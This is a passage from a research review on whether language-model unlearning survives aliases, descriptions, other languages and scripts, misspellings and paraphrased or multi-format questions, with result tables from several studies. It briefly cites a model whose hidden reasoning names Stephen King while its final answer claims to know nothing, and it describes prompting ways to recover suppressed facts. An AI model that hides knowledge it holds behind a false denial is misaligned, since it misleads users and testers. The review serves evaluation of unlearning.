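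The stricter measure still shows a gap for ReGLU. ReGLU reduced the alias-hit rate from 61.4% to 16.7% when questions used the canonical name, but only from 57.8% to 37.0% when they used aliases. An answer such as "I can't discuss T. Swift" can score a hit just by repeating the name in the question. But questions with the canonical name also supply a name to repeat, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

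For descriptions, the two measures conflict. ReGLU's recovery rate was 81.8%, but only 4.0% of its answers named the person, down from 18.8% in the original model. An answer about a described singer can easily repeat keywords from the description itself. ReGLU also badly damaged the model, raising its perplexity on harmless text by 51%. So there is decent evidence that nicknames get around ReGLU, but hardly any that descriptions do.

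ERUF has the lowest recovery rate in every row. Compared with the original model, it reduced recovery by 64 points under the canonical name and 66 points under aliases, so its forgetting seems to carry over to aliases almost completely. The alias-hit rates are less favourable:

| Question refers to the target by | Original, % naming the target | ERUF, % naming the target | Share of mentions left |
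|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical name | 61.4 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Alias only | 57.8 | 7.9 | 14% |
| Relation clue | 37.9 | 9.1 | 24% |
| Masked name | 16.7 | 5.0 | 30% |
| Description only | 18.8 | 9.7 | 52% |

By this measure, ERUF removed nearly all mentions when the question used the person's canonical name, but only about half when it described the person instead. The result for descriptions is the easiest to interpret because the question contains no name for the model to repeat. ERUF's training prompts all use the canonical name, which may be why it works best on questions that use it.

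Pressing the model for an answer also helped. When questions combined an indirect clue with a demand to answer factually or avoid generic replies, ERUF's recovery rate was 34.1%, and 24.9% of its answers named the target.

Mahmood and colleagues again compared the methods on a separate set of 750 questions that left out the canonical name. On the questions that were only about a target, the original model named the target in 31% of its answers. This fell to 7% after ERUF, 15% after ReGLU and 27% after LUNAR, but OPT-OUT and SimNPO made no improvement. Answers after ReGLU contained slightly more of the associated keywords than before, so the model seems to have avoided the name while still discussing the subject.

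ERUF was also tested on RWKU's own questions about four singers. Scores roughly halved on both the plain questions (from 0.74 to 0.36) and the harder probes (from 0.54 to 0.28). The score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell less, from 0.79 to 0.60, and for Taylor Swift it fell only from 0.90 to 0.80.

ERUF's recovery rates may be low partly because it suppresses information about more than its targets. Mahmood and colleagues report that it can also affect other musicians. A model that gives less information about singers in general will reveal less about a particular singer, whatever name or description the prompt uses.

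### Elon Musk without his name

Maharjan and Liu avoid the keyword problem by using multiple-choice questions with a definite answer. Their main target was Elon Musk. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 300 question-answer pairs from his Wikipedia page and was instructed to name him explicitly. The forget set therefore referred to the target in only one way, as in TOFU.

Maharjan and Liu ran gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO on Qwen3 8B and Llama-3 8B. Gradient difference and NPO included a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a retain set of general instructions and questions about related people. They tried several learning rates and up to three passes over the data, and kept only models that no longer wrote Musk's name in answer to direct questions and could still produce coherent text.

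The test used the gold subset of ShadowBench questions about Musk. The original model had identified him and answered correctly on all of them. One question referred to him as the founder of the Boring Company. After unlearning with NPO, Qwen wrote that this was Elon Musk and chose the option about the early funding of SolarCity.

The table compares these results with word overlap on direct questions about Musk and with accuracy on questions about related people.

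| Model and method | Word overlap, direct questions | Musk by description, % correct | Related people, % correct | Musk named in reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.31 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.27 | 58.4 | 76.8 | 93.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.28 | 68.8 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 64.9 | 75.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, original | 0.29 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
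| Gradient ascent | 0.10 | 38.9 | 48.4 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.10 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 2.5 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 36.4 |

After unlearning, Qwen still answered 58% to 69% of questions about Musk correctly, which corresponds to retaining about 45% to 58% of the answers after correcting for lucky guesses. Maharjan and Liu conclude that unlearning acted as a superficial filter on the model's output and left the underlying knowledge in place.

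The results in the column for related people make the evidence for real forgetting even weaker. Qwen was supposed to remember these people, but its accuracy on them also fell, to between 74% and 77%. More than half of the drop on Musk therefore matches a general loss of accuracy that was not specific to him. With gradient difference, the gap in accuracy between Musk and the related people was only 5 points.

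Unlearning looks more successful on Llama, whose accuracy on Musk fell to between 35% and 40%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but its accuracy on related people fell almost as far. After NPO, accuracy was 35.0% on Musk and 36.5% on related people.

### Had the models forgotten him by name?

Maharjan and Liu say the unlearned models fail on direct questions but succeed on descriptions. The evidence for failure on direct questions is thin for two of the three Qwen models, because their word overlap on those questions barely fell after gradient ascent or gradient difference.

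NPO reduced the overlap much more, to 0.112. But it also reduced overlap on the retain set from 0.27 to 0.10, and on general instructions from 0.23 to 0.13. In an early version of the NPO model, overlap on questions about Musk had dropped to 0.10, although the perplexity of the correct answers rose only from 2.5 to 2.8. The model had probably changed how it phrased its answers, which lowers word overlap whether or not it has forgotten anything.

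Perplexity gives better evidence that the final models had forgotten something specific, because the correct answers about Musk became much less likely, and more so than those in the retain set. After gradient ascent, Qwen's perplexity rose from 2.5 to 128 on the correct answers about Musk and from 3.2 to 26 on the retain set. After NPO, it rose to 2,531 for Musk and 466 for the retain set.

Maharjan and Liu don't report how the unlearned models score on the multiple-choice questions when the person's name is put back in. If Qwen would also have scored about 65% on the same questions with "Elon Musk" in them, then the description did not get around the unlearning. The model had instead retained enough knowledge to recognise a correct option, but was less able to write the answer unaided.

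The sample is also small. The percentages for Qwen are consistent with a test of 77 questions about Musk, so the ten-point difference between gradient ascent and gradient difference could be due to chance. Musk appears in so much training text that unlearning with 300 question-answer pairs may remove less of the model's information about him than it would for a less famous person.

### Names in the reasoning

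Musk's name appeared in at least 89% of Qwen's reasoning traces. Maharjan and Liu also found that during training, the name kept appearing in nearly all traces until the model started to break down.

The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to guess which real person the question described, then identify the person each option described. It also included a worked example about Marie Curie. An ordinary user might not ask for this, so the rate in everyday use could be lower. But the unlearned model could still follow the prompt, and anyone trying to recover information could easily write a similar one.

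When Qwen was told not to mention the name in its reasoning, its accuracy on 50 questions fell from 100% to 63%, which suggests that writing the name helps. After allowing for guesses, the model still got about half of the answers without writing the name, so doing so isn't always necessary. Maharjan and Liu don't specify whether they ran this check on the original model or an unlearned one.

A model's reasoning can also contain a forgotten name that its final answer withholds. Zaradoukas and colleagues illustrate this with a model instructed to behave as if it had never heard of Stephen King. When the model is asked who wrote *The Shining*, its private reasoning includes King's name and a reminder not to mention him, but its final answer is that it has no information about the author. This isn't unlearning in the sense used here, because nobody had changed the model's weights. It does show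 why a tester who reads only the final answer can miss a name the model can still produce.

### Famous and obscure people

Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO experiment on Qwen with other people from their three fields. The table gives accuracy on descriptions and the share of reasoning traces that contained the person's name, both in percent. Musk's results are in the first row, under famous people.

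| Field | Famous, correct | Famous, named in reasoning | Obscure, correct | Obscure, named in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Tennis | 79.0 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Actors | 36.6 | 76.7 | 62.5 | 0 |

For famous people, the name came back in at least 74% of traces, but the facts didn't always come back with it. On famous actors, Qwen wrote the name in 76.7% of traces but chose the right option only 36.6% of the time, which corresponds to retaining about 15% of the answers. It could apparently still identify the person but had lost most of the links from that person to other facts. Unlearning seems to have had more effect here than it did for Musk. The high rate of names in the reasoning would not show this on its own.

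The pattern was reversed for obscure people. Their names never appeared in the reasoning, yet accuracy was between 60% and 90%. Maharjan and Liu suggest that the model kept direct associations between facts about a person, so it didn't need to identify the person. They consider this the greater privacy risk, because a filter that looks for forbidden names in the output would find nothing to block.

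This finding matters for unlearning requests because most private individuals are closer to the obscure group than to Elon Musk. But it may rest on very few questions. Maharjan and Liu don't say how many people they tested in each group, and ShadowBench has an average of about eight questions for each obscure technology figure and about eleven for each obscure actor. If each percentage comes from one person, 90% could mean nine correct answers out of ten.

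Lucky guesses are another problem. Before unlearning, Qwen's accuracy on descriptions of obscure actors was only 41%, compared with 25% for guessing, so nearly half of its correct answers may have been guesses. The gold subset reduces this problem for Musk. If Maharjan and Liu applied the same rule to obscure people, the original model must have named them 100% of the time, and unlearning reduced that to zero. That would be a substantial change, even though many of the model's answers stayed correct.

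A correct answer of this kind also may not show knowledge of the person. Suppose a question describes a clockmaker who rebuilt the tide clock at Port Sellick, and one of the options says her mother piloted a ferry. A model that has never seen anything about Teodora Vashkirin might choose that option because ferries and tide clocks are both found in harbours. Matching the options by gender, period and fame, as ShadowBench does, doesn't remove such clues.

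If the model relies on something it learned about Teodora, the answer reveals personal information even though it never names her. But the multiple-choice format limits how much this proves, because the questioner has to list the ferry as an option, so the model confirms a guess rather than producing the fact unprompted.

A reference model would help separate the two explanations, but none exists for real people. We therefore can't tell from the results for obscure people how much of the 60% to 90% accuracy comes from knowledge that unlearning should have removed.

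## Misspellings, other scripts and other languages

Translating a question about Teodora Vashkirin into Spanish leaves her name unchanged, but translating it into Russian changes the name to "Теодора Вашкирин". Tests in other languages and scripts therefore give some evidence about whether unlearning survives a change in how a name is written, although they also change the rest of the question. Researchers have tested many languages and, in less depth, changes of script. We found no published unlearning test that uses misspelt names.

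### The same facts in 174 languages and scripts

The largest study, which Skow and colleagues published in September 2026, covers 174 combinations of language and script. They taught TOFU's facts about invented authors to three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning a separate copy of each model for each of 27 languages. They then made each of the 81 copies forget the facts in the language it had learned them in, applying SimNPO, RMU and gradient difference separately. Another 44 models that had learned the facts in three languages brought the total to 287 unlearned models.

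The study varies the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. This matters because a model can often understand a question in a language in which it can't state the answer. Learning the facts in one language raised the average likelihood of the right answers by 0.82 in that language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

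Written answers show the same difference. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5 7B the facts in English and asked about them in German. The model scored 11 out of 100 when it answered the German questions in German, and 61 points higher when told to answer in English.

The table shows the percentage of learned access that each unlearning method removed in the 174-language study. At 100, the unlearned model assigns the right answers no higher probability than the reference model does. In the last two columns, both the questions and the answers are in another language.

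| Method | Trained language | Only question changed | Both changed | Languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |

A value above 100 means residual access is negative: unlearning has overshot the reference model, which isn't better forgetting. For example, if the average likelihood of the right answers was 0.50 in the original model and 0.10 in the reference model, the difference is 0.40. If unlearning lowers the likelihood to 0.06, it has removed 0.44, or 110% of that difference.

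When only the question's language changed, about 9% of the access remained on average after SimNPO or RMU. When the answer also had to be in another language, 18% remained after SimNPO and more than 36% after RMU. However, these are shares of a much smaller gain. In nearly half of the other languages, the original model had learned too little for a useful test.

The averages also combine very different results across languages. In the worst language, the model typically kept three quarters of its access to the facts after RMU, although it had fully forgotten them in the language of the forget set.

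A 2024 study by Minseok Choi and colleagues found that unlearning in one language can leave sensitive information exposed in low-resource languages, those with little training text, according to *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). Most of the worst cases in the 174-language study were also low-resource languages, but after RMU, Russian had the most access left in 27 of 70 models and English in another 10. Testing only low-resource languages would have missed these cases.

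### Facts learned in one language or in several

Models in the main experiment had learned each fact in only one language. A well-known person appears in training text in many languages, and forgetting seems to spread much less in that case.

Farashah and colleagues fine-tuned the model Aya Expanse 8B on TOFU in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of TOFU's fictitious authors in one language at a time. They also trained a reference model, so their published probabilities can be converted into residual access. The table shows residual access, in percent, after unlearning in English.

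| Question and answer in | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| English | −10 | 18 |
| French | 16 | 67 |
| Indonesian | 23 | 77 |
| Korean | 24 | 70 |
| Russian | 45 | 83 |
| Japanese | 56 | 87 |
| Hebrew | 62 | 86 |
| Arabic | 65 | 90 |
| Farsi | 68 | 94 |
| Hindi | 82 | 97 |

The two columns don't show which method's forgetting spreads better across languages, because NPO had forgotten less in English to begin with. Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays largely within the language of the forget set. This fits the NPO results well, but it fits gradient difference less well, since that method removed 84% of the access in French without any French examples.

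Skow and colleagues also ran SimNPO on models that had learned the facts in six languages. Unlearning in one language, even the best choice of the six, left an average of 44% to 77% of the access in the other five, depending on the model and the set of languages. The same method had left 18% when the facts were learned in a single language. The two experiments differ in other ways, and each figure for the six-language models comes from one training run, but how the models learned the facts probably explains most of the gap.

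The models also wrote these facts out. After unlearning in English alone, 55.3% of the six-language models' answers about the forget set disclosed every fact in full. (Unlearning in all six languages cut this to 13.7%, but raised the share of gibberish from 3.1% to 16.9%.)

One plausible explanation is that a model taught a fact in both Russian and English links the Russian question directly to the answer, and an English forget set doesn't train on that link. Similarly, if many training documents state facts about Teodora Vashkirin under the nickname "Wren", unlearning "Teodora Vashkirin" may leave more behind than if the model had to work out that Wren was the same person.

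*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,000 fictional actors and film directors in five languages, but each person exists in only one language, and the results pool all five. The dataset therefore can't show whether forgetting someone in French carries over to questions in Italian.

### Which languages does forgetting reach?

Most people who use unlearning will probably have a forget set in English, whatever language the model learned the facts in. Xiang and colleagues tested this case by teaching Qwen2.5 7B facts in one language and unlearning them in another. They used direct preference optimization, which here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. Another model scored the answers on whether they meant the same as the reference answer. The table gives scores out of 100 in the language the model learned the facts in, before and after unlearning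 in English.

| Facts learned in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 99 | 44 |
| German | 90 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 |

Averaged over five forget sets, unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in Turkish or German, but no measurable amount of what it had learned in Chinese. The difference is far larger than the margins of error. Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads best between languages that share a script and a family. Turkish shares a script with English but isn't related to it, so the script seems to matter by itself.

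Another possible reason is how names are spelled. Turkish and German questions usually spell an author's name as the English forget set does, while Russian and Chinese questions use different characters and therefore different tokens. In the Aya Expanse results, the two other Latin-script languages, French and Indonesian, were also among the three with the least remaining access. But Korean was the third, so shared spelling can't be the whole explanation. No one has tested translated questions with the name left unchanged, which would separate the effect of the name's spelling from that of the language.

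Translating a question into French can change the name in it. Farashah and colleagues used Google's translation service, which in one example turned "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" into "Basil Mahfouz Al-Koweïtien". After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model invented an award for him when asked in English, but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. The wording, language and surname all changed, so any of them could be responsible.

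Researchers disagree about what else makes forgetting spread between languages. According to Farashah and colleagues, TaiMing Lu and Philipp Koehn attribute it mainly to how much training text a language has. Farashah's team instead found that forgetting spread further between languages with similar sentence structure. The correlation was modest (0.35 to 0.40), and the team didn't test script as a factor.

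They also disagree about which languages affect others more. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning in English or Chinese tends to affect other languages more than the reverse. In one example from Farashah and colleagues, unlearning in Russian affected English more than the reverse, but this was with a version of gradient difference that adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions. With plain gradient difference, the two effects were nearly equal.

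Unlearning spreads further across languages when it changes a behavior than when it removes facts. Farashah and colleagues trained the same model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invite a stereotype, and it then gave fewer stereotyped answers in all the other languages too. A single new response may carry over more easily than the loss of many separate facts.

Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for the same questions before and after unlearning, to find where in the model unlearning acts. The vectors stayed close through the early and middle layers, where questions in different languages are represented similarly, and diverged mainly in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer. This fits the finding that forgetting weakens when the answer has to be in a new language.

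Similar vectors don't prove that a model still holds a fact, so the researchers tried to reverse the change. They made the original model unlearn a different group of authors, measured how this shifted its vectors for English questions, and subtracted that shift from the first unlearned model's vectors as it answered. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, and it also restored part of it in the other languages. They chose the strength of the correction using the forgotten facts themselves, so the figures show the most this approach can recover. Unlearning had evidently suppressed many of these facts without removing them.

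### Hindi in two scripts

Transliteration changes the script but keeps the language. Skow and colleagues tested it with Hindi questions written in the usual Devanagari script and in Latin letters. The answers were always in Devanagari. One question was which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. After unlearning on the questions in Latin letters, the likelihood of the right answer changed as follows.

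| Script of the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 0.538 | below 0.001 |
| Devanagari | 0.984 | 0.955 |

Unlearning removed the fact in one script and left almost all of it in the other. But the whole question changes script, so this doesn't show whether changing the script of the name alone would recover the fact. The romanised version also has accents that people seldom type, as in "Kālkidān Aberā".

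The averages over 16 training runs point the same way. They use the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable. If $\Delta$ is the rise caused by unlearning, the "matched-form advantage" is

$$A=\overline{\Delta}_{\text{same script}}-\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other script}}.$$

The same-script advantage was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, with eight runs each. A positive value means that unlearning suppressed the answer more when the test questions were in the same script as the training questions.

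Each extra unit divides the probability by about 2.7, so 6.05 corresponds to a factor of about 420 and 8.26 to about 3,900. It isn't clear whether these factors apply to each token or to the whole answer. If 6.05 is the total for a ten-token answer, the factor is only about 1.8 per token. The Abera example suggests the larger, per-token effect, because its likelihoods are per-token averages and the two scripts differ by at least 6.26.

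The advantage doesn't show how much access was left in the other script. These runs all stopped after 100 training steps, regardless of how much the model had forgotten, so a large advantage could partly reflect excessive suppression in the trained script.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where changing only the question's language left about 9% of the access. The model probably learned the fact from Devanagari questions, since its starting likelihood was 0.984 in Devanagari and 0.538 in Latin letters. That could explain the result, because unlearning on romanised questions would block an indirect path to the fact and leave the direct one open. But it doesn't explain the weak removal that Skow and colleagues also report in the opposite direction.

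A second study had more success across scripts. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, used romanised versions of both Hindi and Chinese. They tested their own method, UNLEARN, which looks for the directions in the model's weights that hold the unwanted material and removes them. They count forgetting as successful if TOFU's statistical test gives a p-value above 0.1, meaning that it finds no clear difference from the reference model. (They describe the comparison as one with the original model, but the near-zero values for models before unlearning show that it can't be.)

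Forgetting transferred from one script to the other in five of eight cases. The remaining three narrowly missed the threshold, with values between 0.085 and 0.092, but elsewhere the paper gives one of these values, for Llama 4, as 0.285, which would pass.

Lizzo and Heck may have found more transfer because they romanised the answers as well as the questions, or because they didn't test SimNPO or RMU. A high p-value also doesn't prove that the two models are the same. UNLEARN did some damage to Aya 23, whose general score in Devanagari fell from 0.39 to 0.32 when it unlearned the facts in romanised Hindi. Still, the results suggest that whether forgetting carries over between scripts depends at least partly on the method.

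They conclude that most existing methods fail across languages. But gradient ascent, gradient difference and several others had already failed the test in English, with an English forget set, so these methods' failure in Spanish adds little evidence about whether unlearning transfers across languages.

### Which English rewordings leave most access

Skow and colleagues also reworded TOFU's English questions using a scheme with 25 types of paraphrase, and compared nine of the types after unlearning with SimNPO. One type "wins" against another if it gives the right answer a higher likelihood on the same question. The table lists the types by their average win rate, in percent.

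| What changes in the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb, such as "can" or "might" | 77.7 | 67.6 |
| Use of subordinate clauses | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| Sentence form, such as a request in place of a question | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| A word, for an ordinary synonym | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| A word, for one that means the same in this context | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| Arrangement of information across clauses or sentences | 37.3 | 44.2 |
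| One word for several, or the reverse | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| Active or passive voice | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| Word order | 37.6 | 41.7 |

Changes of modal verb ranked first in all three model families, but their lead was even larger before unlearning, so these wordings make the right answer more likely with or without unlearning. Subordinate clauses and sentence form are more interesting because their win rates rose after unlearning. In one example, a request beginning "Tell me" gave the right answer a likelihood of 0.827, against 0.621 for a "What is" question about the same author.

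The differences are small, and some types cover fewer than 30 questions. The win rate also shows only which wording did better, not how much the model still knew.

Two types in the scheme bear directly on names. One replaces a name with another expression for the same person or thing, and the other uses a different spelling of a word. The published ranking includes neither, possibly because TOFU's authors are invented and have few other names. The spelling type also covers accepted alternatives, such as "colour" for "color", so results for it wouldn't necessarily have shown what happens with misspellings.

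### Misspelt names

Whether unlearning survives a misspelt name is therefore untested. A basic test would only require misspelling the authors' names in TOFU's questions and putting the questions to the original, reference and unlearned models.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews evidence that language software does worse on misspelt text in tasks such as classification and translation, even when people can read the text easily. As with nicknames, a test should therefore use only misspellings that the model recognised before unlearning.

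Forgetting will probably carry over better to misspellings than to nicknames. Misspellings usually share some tokens with the canonical name, and Nishida and colleagues found that ordinary models generally handle them better than they handle aliases.

The Hindi result is a reason for caution, because the model clearly identified the author in both scripts but stopped giving the fact in only one. A typing error changes a question far less than a new script does, but it can split a rare surname into different tokens. If unlearning mainly changed the model's response to the original tokens, the misspelled name might still retrieve the facts.

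A spelling corrector placed in front of the model could change some misspellings back to the canonical name. Sperduti and Moreo note that many commercial systems correct text this way. They also warn that some people misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A dictionary-based corrector may not know a surname like Vashkirin, and it offers no protection if people can download the model and run it without the corrector.

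Misspellings can also appear in the model's answers. Farashah and colleagues tested a model after unlearning in English by asking it in Indonesian where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. It called him "Basil Mahfouz al-Kate" but correctly gave his birthplace as Kuwait City. A search of the output only for his exact name would have missed this answer.

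## The same fact asked in other words

A user can also change a question but keep the name in it. Skow and colleagues found only small differences between types of English paraphrase after unlearning with SimNPO. Larger changes include asking the model to fill in a blank, choose from a list, draw an inference or reconsider its first answer. Unlearning often works less well on these questions, although part of the apparent gap comes from general damage to the models or from the design of the tests.

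### One fact in four formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, built the ORT benchmark around 200 famous people. It tests for facts in four formats, shown here with Teodora Vashkirin.

| Format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What did Teodora Vashkirin's mother pilot? | ferry |
| Fill in the blank | Teodora Vashkirin's mother piloted a ___ | ferry |
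| Multiple choice | The same blank with four lettered options | B |
| Letter by letter | The direct question, with an instruction to spell the answer | f_e_r_r_y |

The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the blanks, and the letter-by-letter questions cover the same facts as the direct questions.

Ye and colleagues compared four unlearning methods. Refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO) used question-answer pairs as the forget set, while gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) used ordinary text about the person. The table shows how much, in percent, each method reduced the probability of the right answer in Llama3 8B. Figures in brackets are for facts the model should have kept.

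| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.1 (48.1) | 34.0 (29.1) | 5.7 (5.3) | 19.2 (13.9) |
| DPO | 48.9 (33.0) | 27.3 (20.4) | 4.5 (1.2) | 11.6 (6.1) |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 (8.4) | 49.0 (21.0) | 20.0 (8.4) | 14.6 (4.2) |
| NPO | 46.8 (6.4) | 53.4 (21.3) | 19.6 (6.9) | 17.3 (5.3) |

Refusal training had a large effect on direct questions, a smaller one on fill-in-the-blank questions and almost none on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues call this cross-task transfer failure, meaning that forgetting weakens as the question format becomes less like that of the forget set. The model has learned to answer questions with "I don't know", but multiple-choice questions require a letter. The side effects fit this explanation. Refusal training and DPO barely changed the model's results on two general multiple-choice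 benchmarks but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, which requires written answers.

Gradient ascent and NPO worked about as well on fill-in-the-blank questions as on direct questions, but much worse on the other two formats. Ye and colleagues call this unseen token generalization failure. In Teodora's case, training would have made the token "ferry" less likely, but not "B" or "f", so the model could still use the fact to answer with other tokens.

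Multiple choice may also be easier because the model only has to rank the right answer above the other options. Gradient ascent can halve the probability of "ferry" and still leave it more likely than "tram". The letter-by-letter results are better evidence for the token explanation because those questions offer no options.

Guessing also exaggerates the gap, because a model without the relevant knowledge would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%. That probability was 71.5% before unlearning, so it could fall by at most about 46.5 percentage points. Gradient ascent achieved about 31% of that reduction and refusal training about 9%, which are still small effects.

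The figures in brackets show that refusal training was also poorly targeted. It reduced the probability of correct answers to direct questions by 58% for the targets, but also by 48% for people the model should have remembered. Most of the effect was a general tendency to refuse, so there was little forgetting specific to the targets that could carry over to other formats. Gradient ascent and NPO were much more selective.

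In Mistral 7B, gradient ascent and NPO reduced the probability of the right letter in multiple choice by less than 4%, which again suggests that the knowledge survived. With letter-by-letter answers, NPO reduced it by 80%, but also by 72% for facts the model was meant to keep, so the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that unlearning should act on the concept and not on one way of expressing it, as their own method, ROCR, aims to do.

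### Rewordings, reversals and inferences

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) presents UGBench, a benchmark covering 13 unlearning methods. UGBench rewords questions from TOFU and from a set about the Harry Potter books. It also uses facts from ZsRE, a knowledge-editing dataset, for three other kinds of question. If the forgotten fact is that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, the reversed question is who William's father is. The one-step inference question is when Charles's son has his birthday, and the alias question uses the name "Charles Philip Arthur George" for Charles.

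In one example, a model's forgetting depended on how the question was worded. After unlearning, the model said that the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was best known for travelogues. But when asked for which genre of literature he was "best recognized", it gave the right answer, French literature.

The average results are harder to interpret. The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer after LLaMA2 7B unlearned ten TOFU authors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to memorise the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

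| Model | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| Task vectors | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| PERMU | 39.0 | 31.6 |

After gradient ascent, the right answer to a reworded question was still about five times as likely as in the reference model, and it was even more likely with the original wording. These methods had barely made the model forget the facts, so the results for reworded questions aren't evidence that forgetting failed to carry over. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that the models kept similar general ability, which may be one reason the unlearning was so weak. Their Harry Potter results for the same model have the same problem.

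On ZsRE, the small model Phi-1.3B scored between 90 and 99 out of 100 on inference questions after every method that changed its weights, except Wang and colleagues' own. The reference model scored 49. Scores this high are surprising for a model of this size. It may have memorised the inference questions during fine-tuning, which would let it answer them without using the forgotten fact.

A test on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gives a better comparison because unlearning worked better on the original questions. Across eight methods, the probability of the right answer was 35% to 43% on the original questions, in almost the same range on reworded questions, and 55% to 59% on inference questions. Unlearning therefore seems to have carried over to reworded questions, but less well to inference questions. Without the probabilities from before unlearning, though, it isn't clear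 how much of this difference already existed.

PERMU, Wang and colleagues' own method, relies on the same effect as causal tracing, in which noise in a name's vectors stops the model recalling facts about its bearer. PERMU adds noise to the 40% of a question's tokens to which the model is most sensitive. If $x$ is the original question and $x'$ the noisy one, it trains the model towards

$$p(y|x')-C\,p(y|x),$$

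where $p$ is the model's distribution over next tokens and $C$ is 0.1. The subtraction lowers the probability of every token the model associates with the answer, including those in other wordings of it.

PERMU forgot much more than the other methods in the table, with either wording of the question. But it also reduced the probability of right answers about the remaining authors to 85%, compared with about 98% after gradient ascent or NPO. Its advantage disappeared on the alias questions, where it scored 85.5 out of 100 and task vectors scored 84.9. One possible reason is that the tokens it adds noise to are often those of the subject's name. A faster version that adds noise only to the name scored 87.2.

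Wang and colleagues also found that models can still give unlearned answers in different words. A model that had unlearned two TOFU authors through DPO still gave paraphrased versions of the right answers an average probability of 17.5%. Also rewording the questions raised this by only 0.4 percentage points. A later version of their work tests 15 methods and again finds that unlearned models recall paraphrased answers.

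### Asking in many ways

*Unlearning That Lasts* applies its worst-case scoring to 100 facts about five historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Most answers are specific dates, names or places, which are hard to guess. Each fact has 15 paraphrased questions, and the model answers each one both alone and after three question-answer pairs drawn at random from the retain set.

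When a fact counted as remembered if the model answered any version of the question correctly, measured accuracy after unlearning was up to 43% higher than with a single question. But the original model's accuracy also rose by 31%. On RWKU, with nine paraphrases, the increase was 17% for the original model and 6% to 28% after unlearning. It isn't clear whether these figures are relative increases or percentage points. Much of the increase therefore comes from giving any model more chances, and doesn't show that unlearning in particular depends on wording.

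A fairer comparison applies the same worst-case test before and after unlearning. The table gives the percentage of facts recovered by at least one version of the question. The history results are from Llama-3.2 3B, and the RWKU results are from Phi-3-mini.

| Model | History facts | RWKU questions | RWKU blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 78.6 | 91.0 |
| Refusal training | not tested | 74.8 | 89.1 |
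| NPO | 6.0 | 50.4 | 55.4 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 42.7 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 42.0 | 48.2 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0 | 22.1 | 22.3 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 6.1 | 16.3 |

On RWKU, nearly every fact could still be recovered after refusal training by asking in enough different ways. JensUn, the new method in *Unlearning That Lasts*, also trains the model to give a fixed refusal ("No idea"), yet no version of the question recovered any of the history facts. A refusal objective can therefore work on new wordings. JensUn differs from ordinary refusal training mainly in its loss, which is bounded and changes the model gently at first. On RWKU, its success was less complete, and accuracy on related questions the model should still answer fell from 61% to 42%.

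The forget set for the history facts contained five paraphrases of each question, none of which appeared in the test. These paraphrases may help explain why NPO left only 6% of the history facts accessible but half of the facts in RWKU, where the forget set was ordinary text. The models and facts also differ, so the paraphrases may not be the main cause. The history test uses only open questions, so it doesn't show how JensUn would do on ORT's multiple-choice or letter-by-letter formats.

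### Asking the model to think again

A user who gets a wrong answer may reply that it is wrong. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how two models respond to this kind of follow-up, using WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. In one test, they told the model that its first answer was wrong and removed that option. In another, they only asked it to reconsider, without saying whether its first answer was right.

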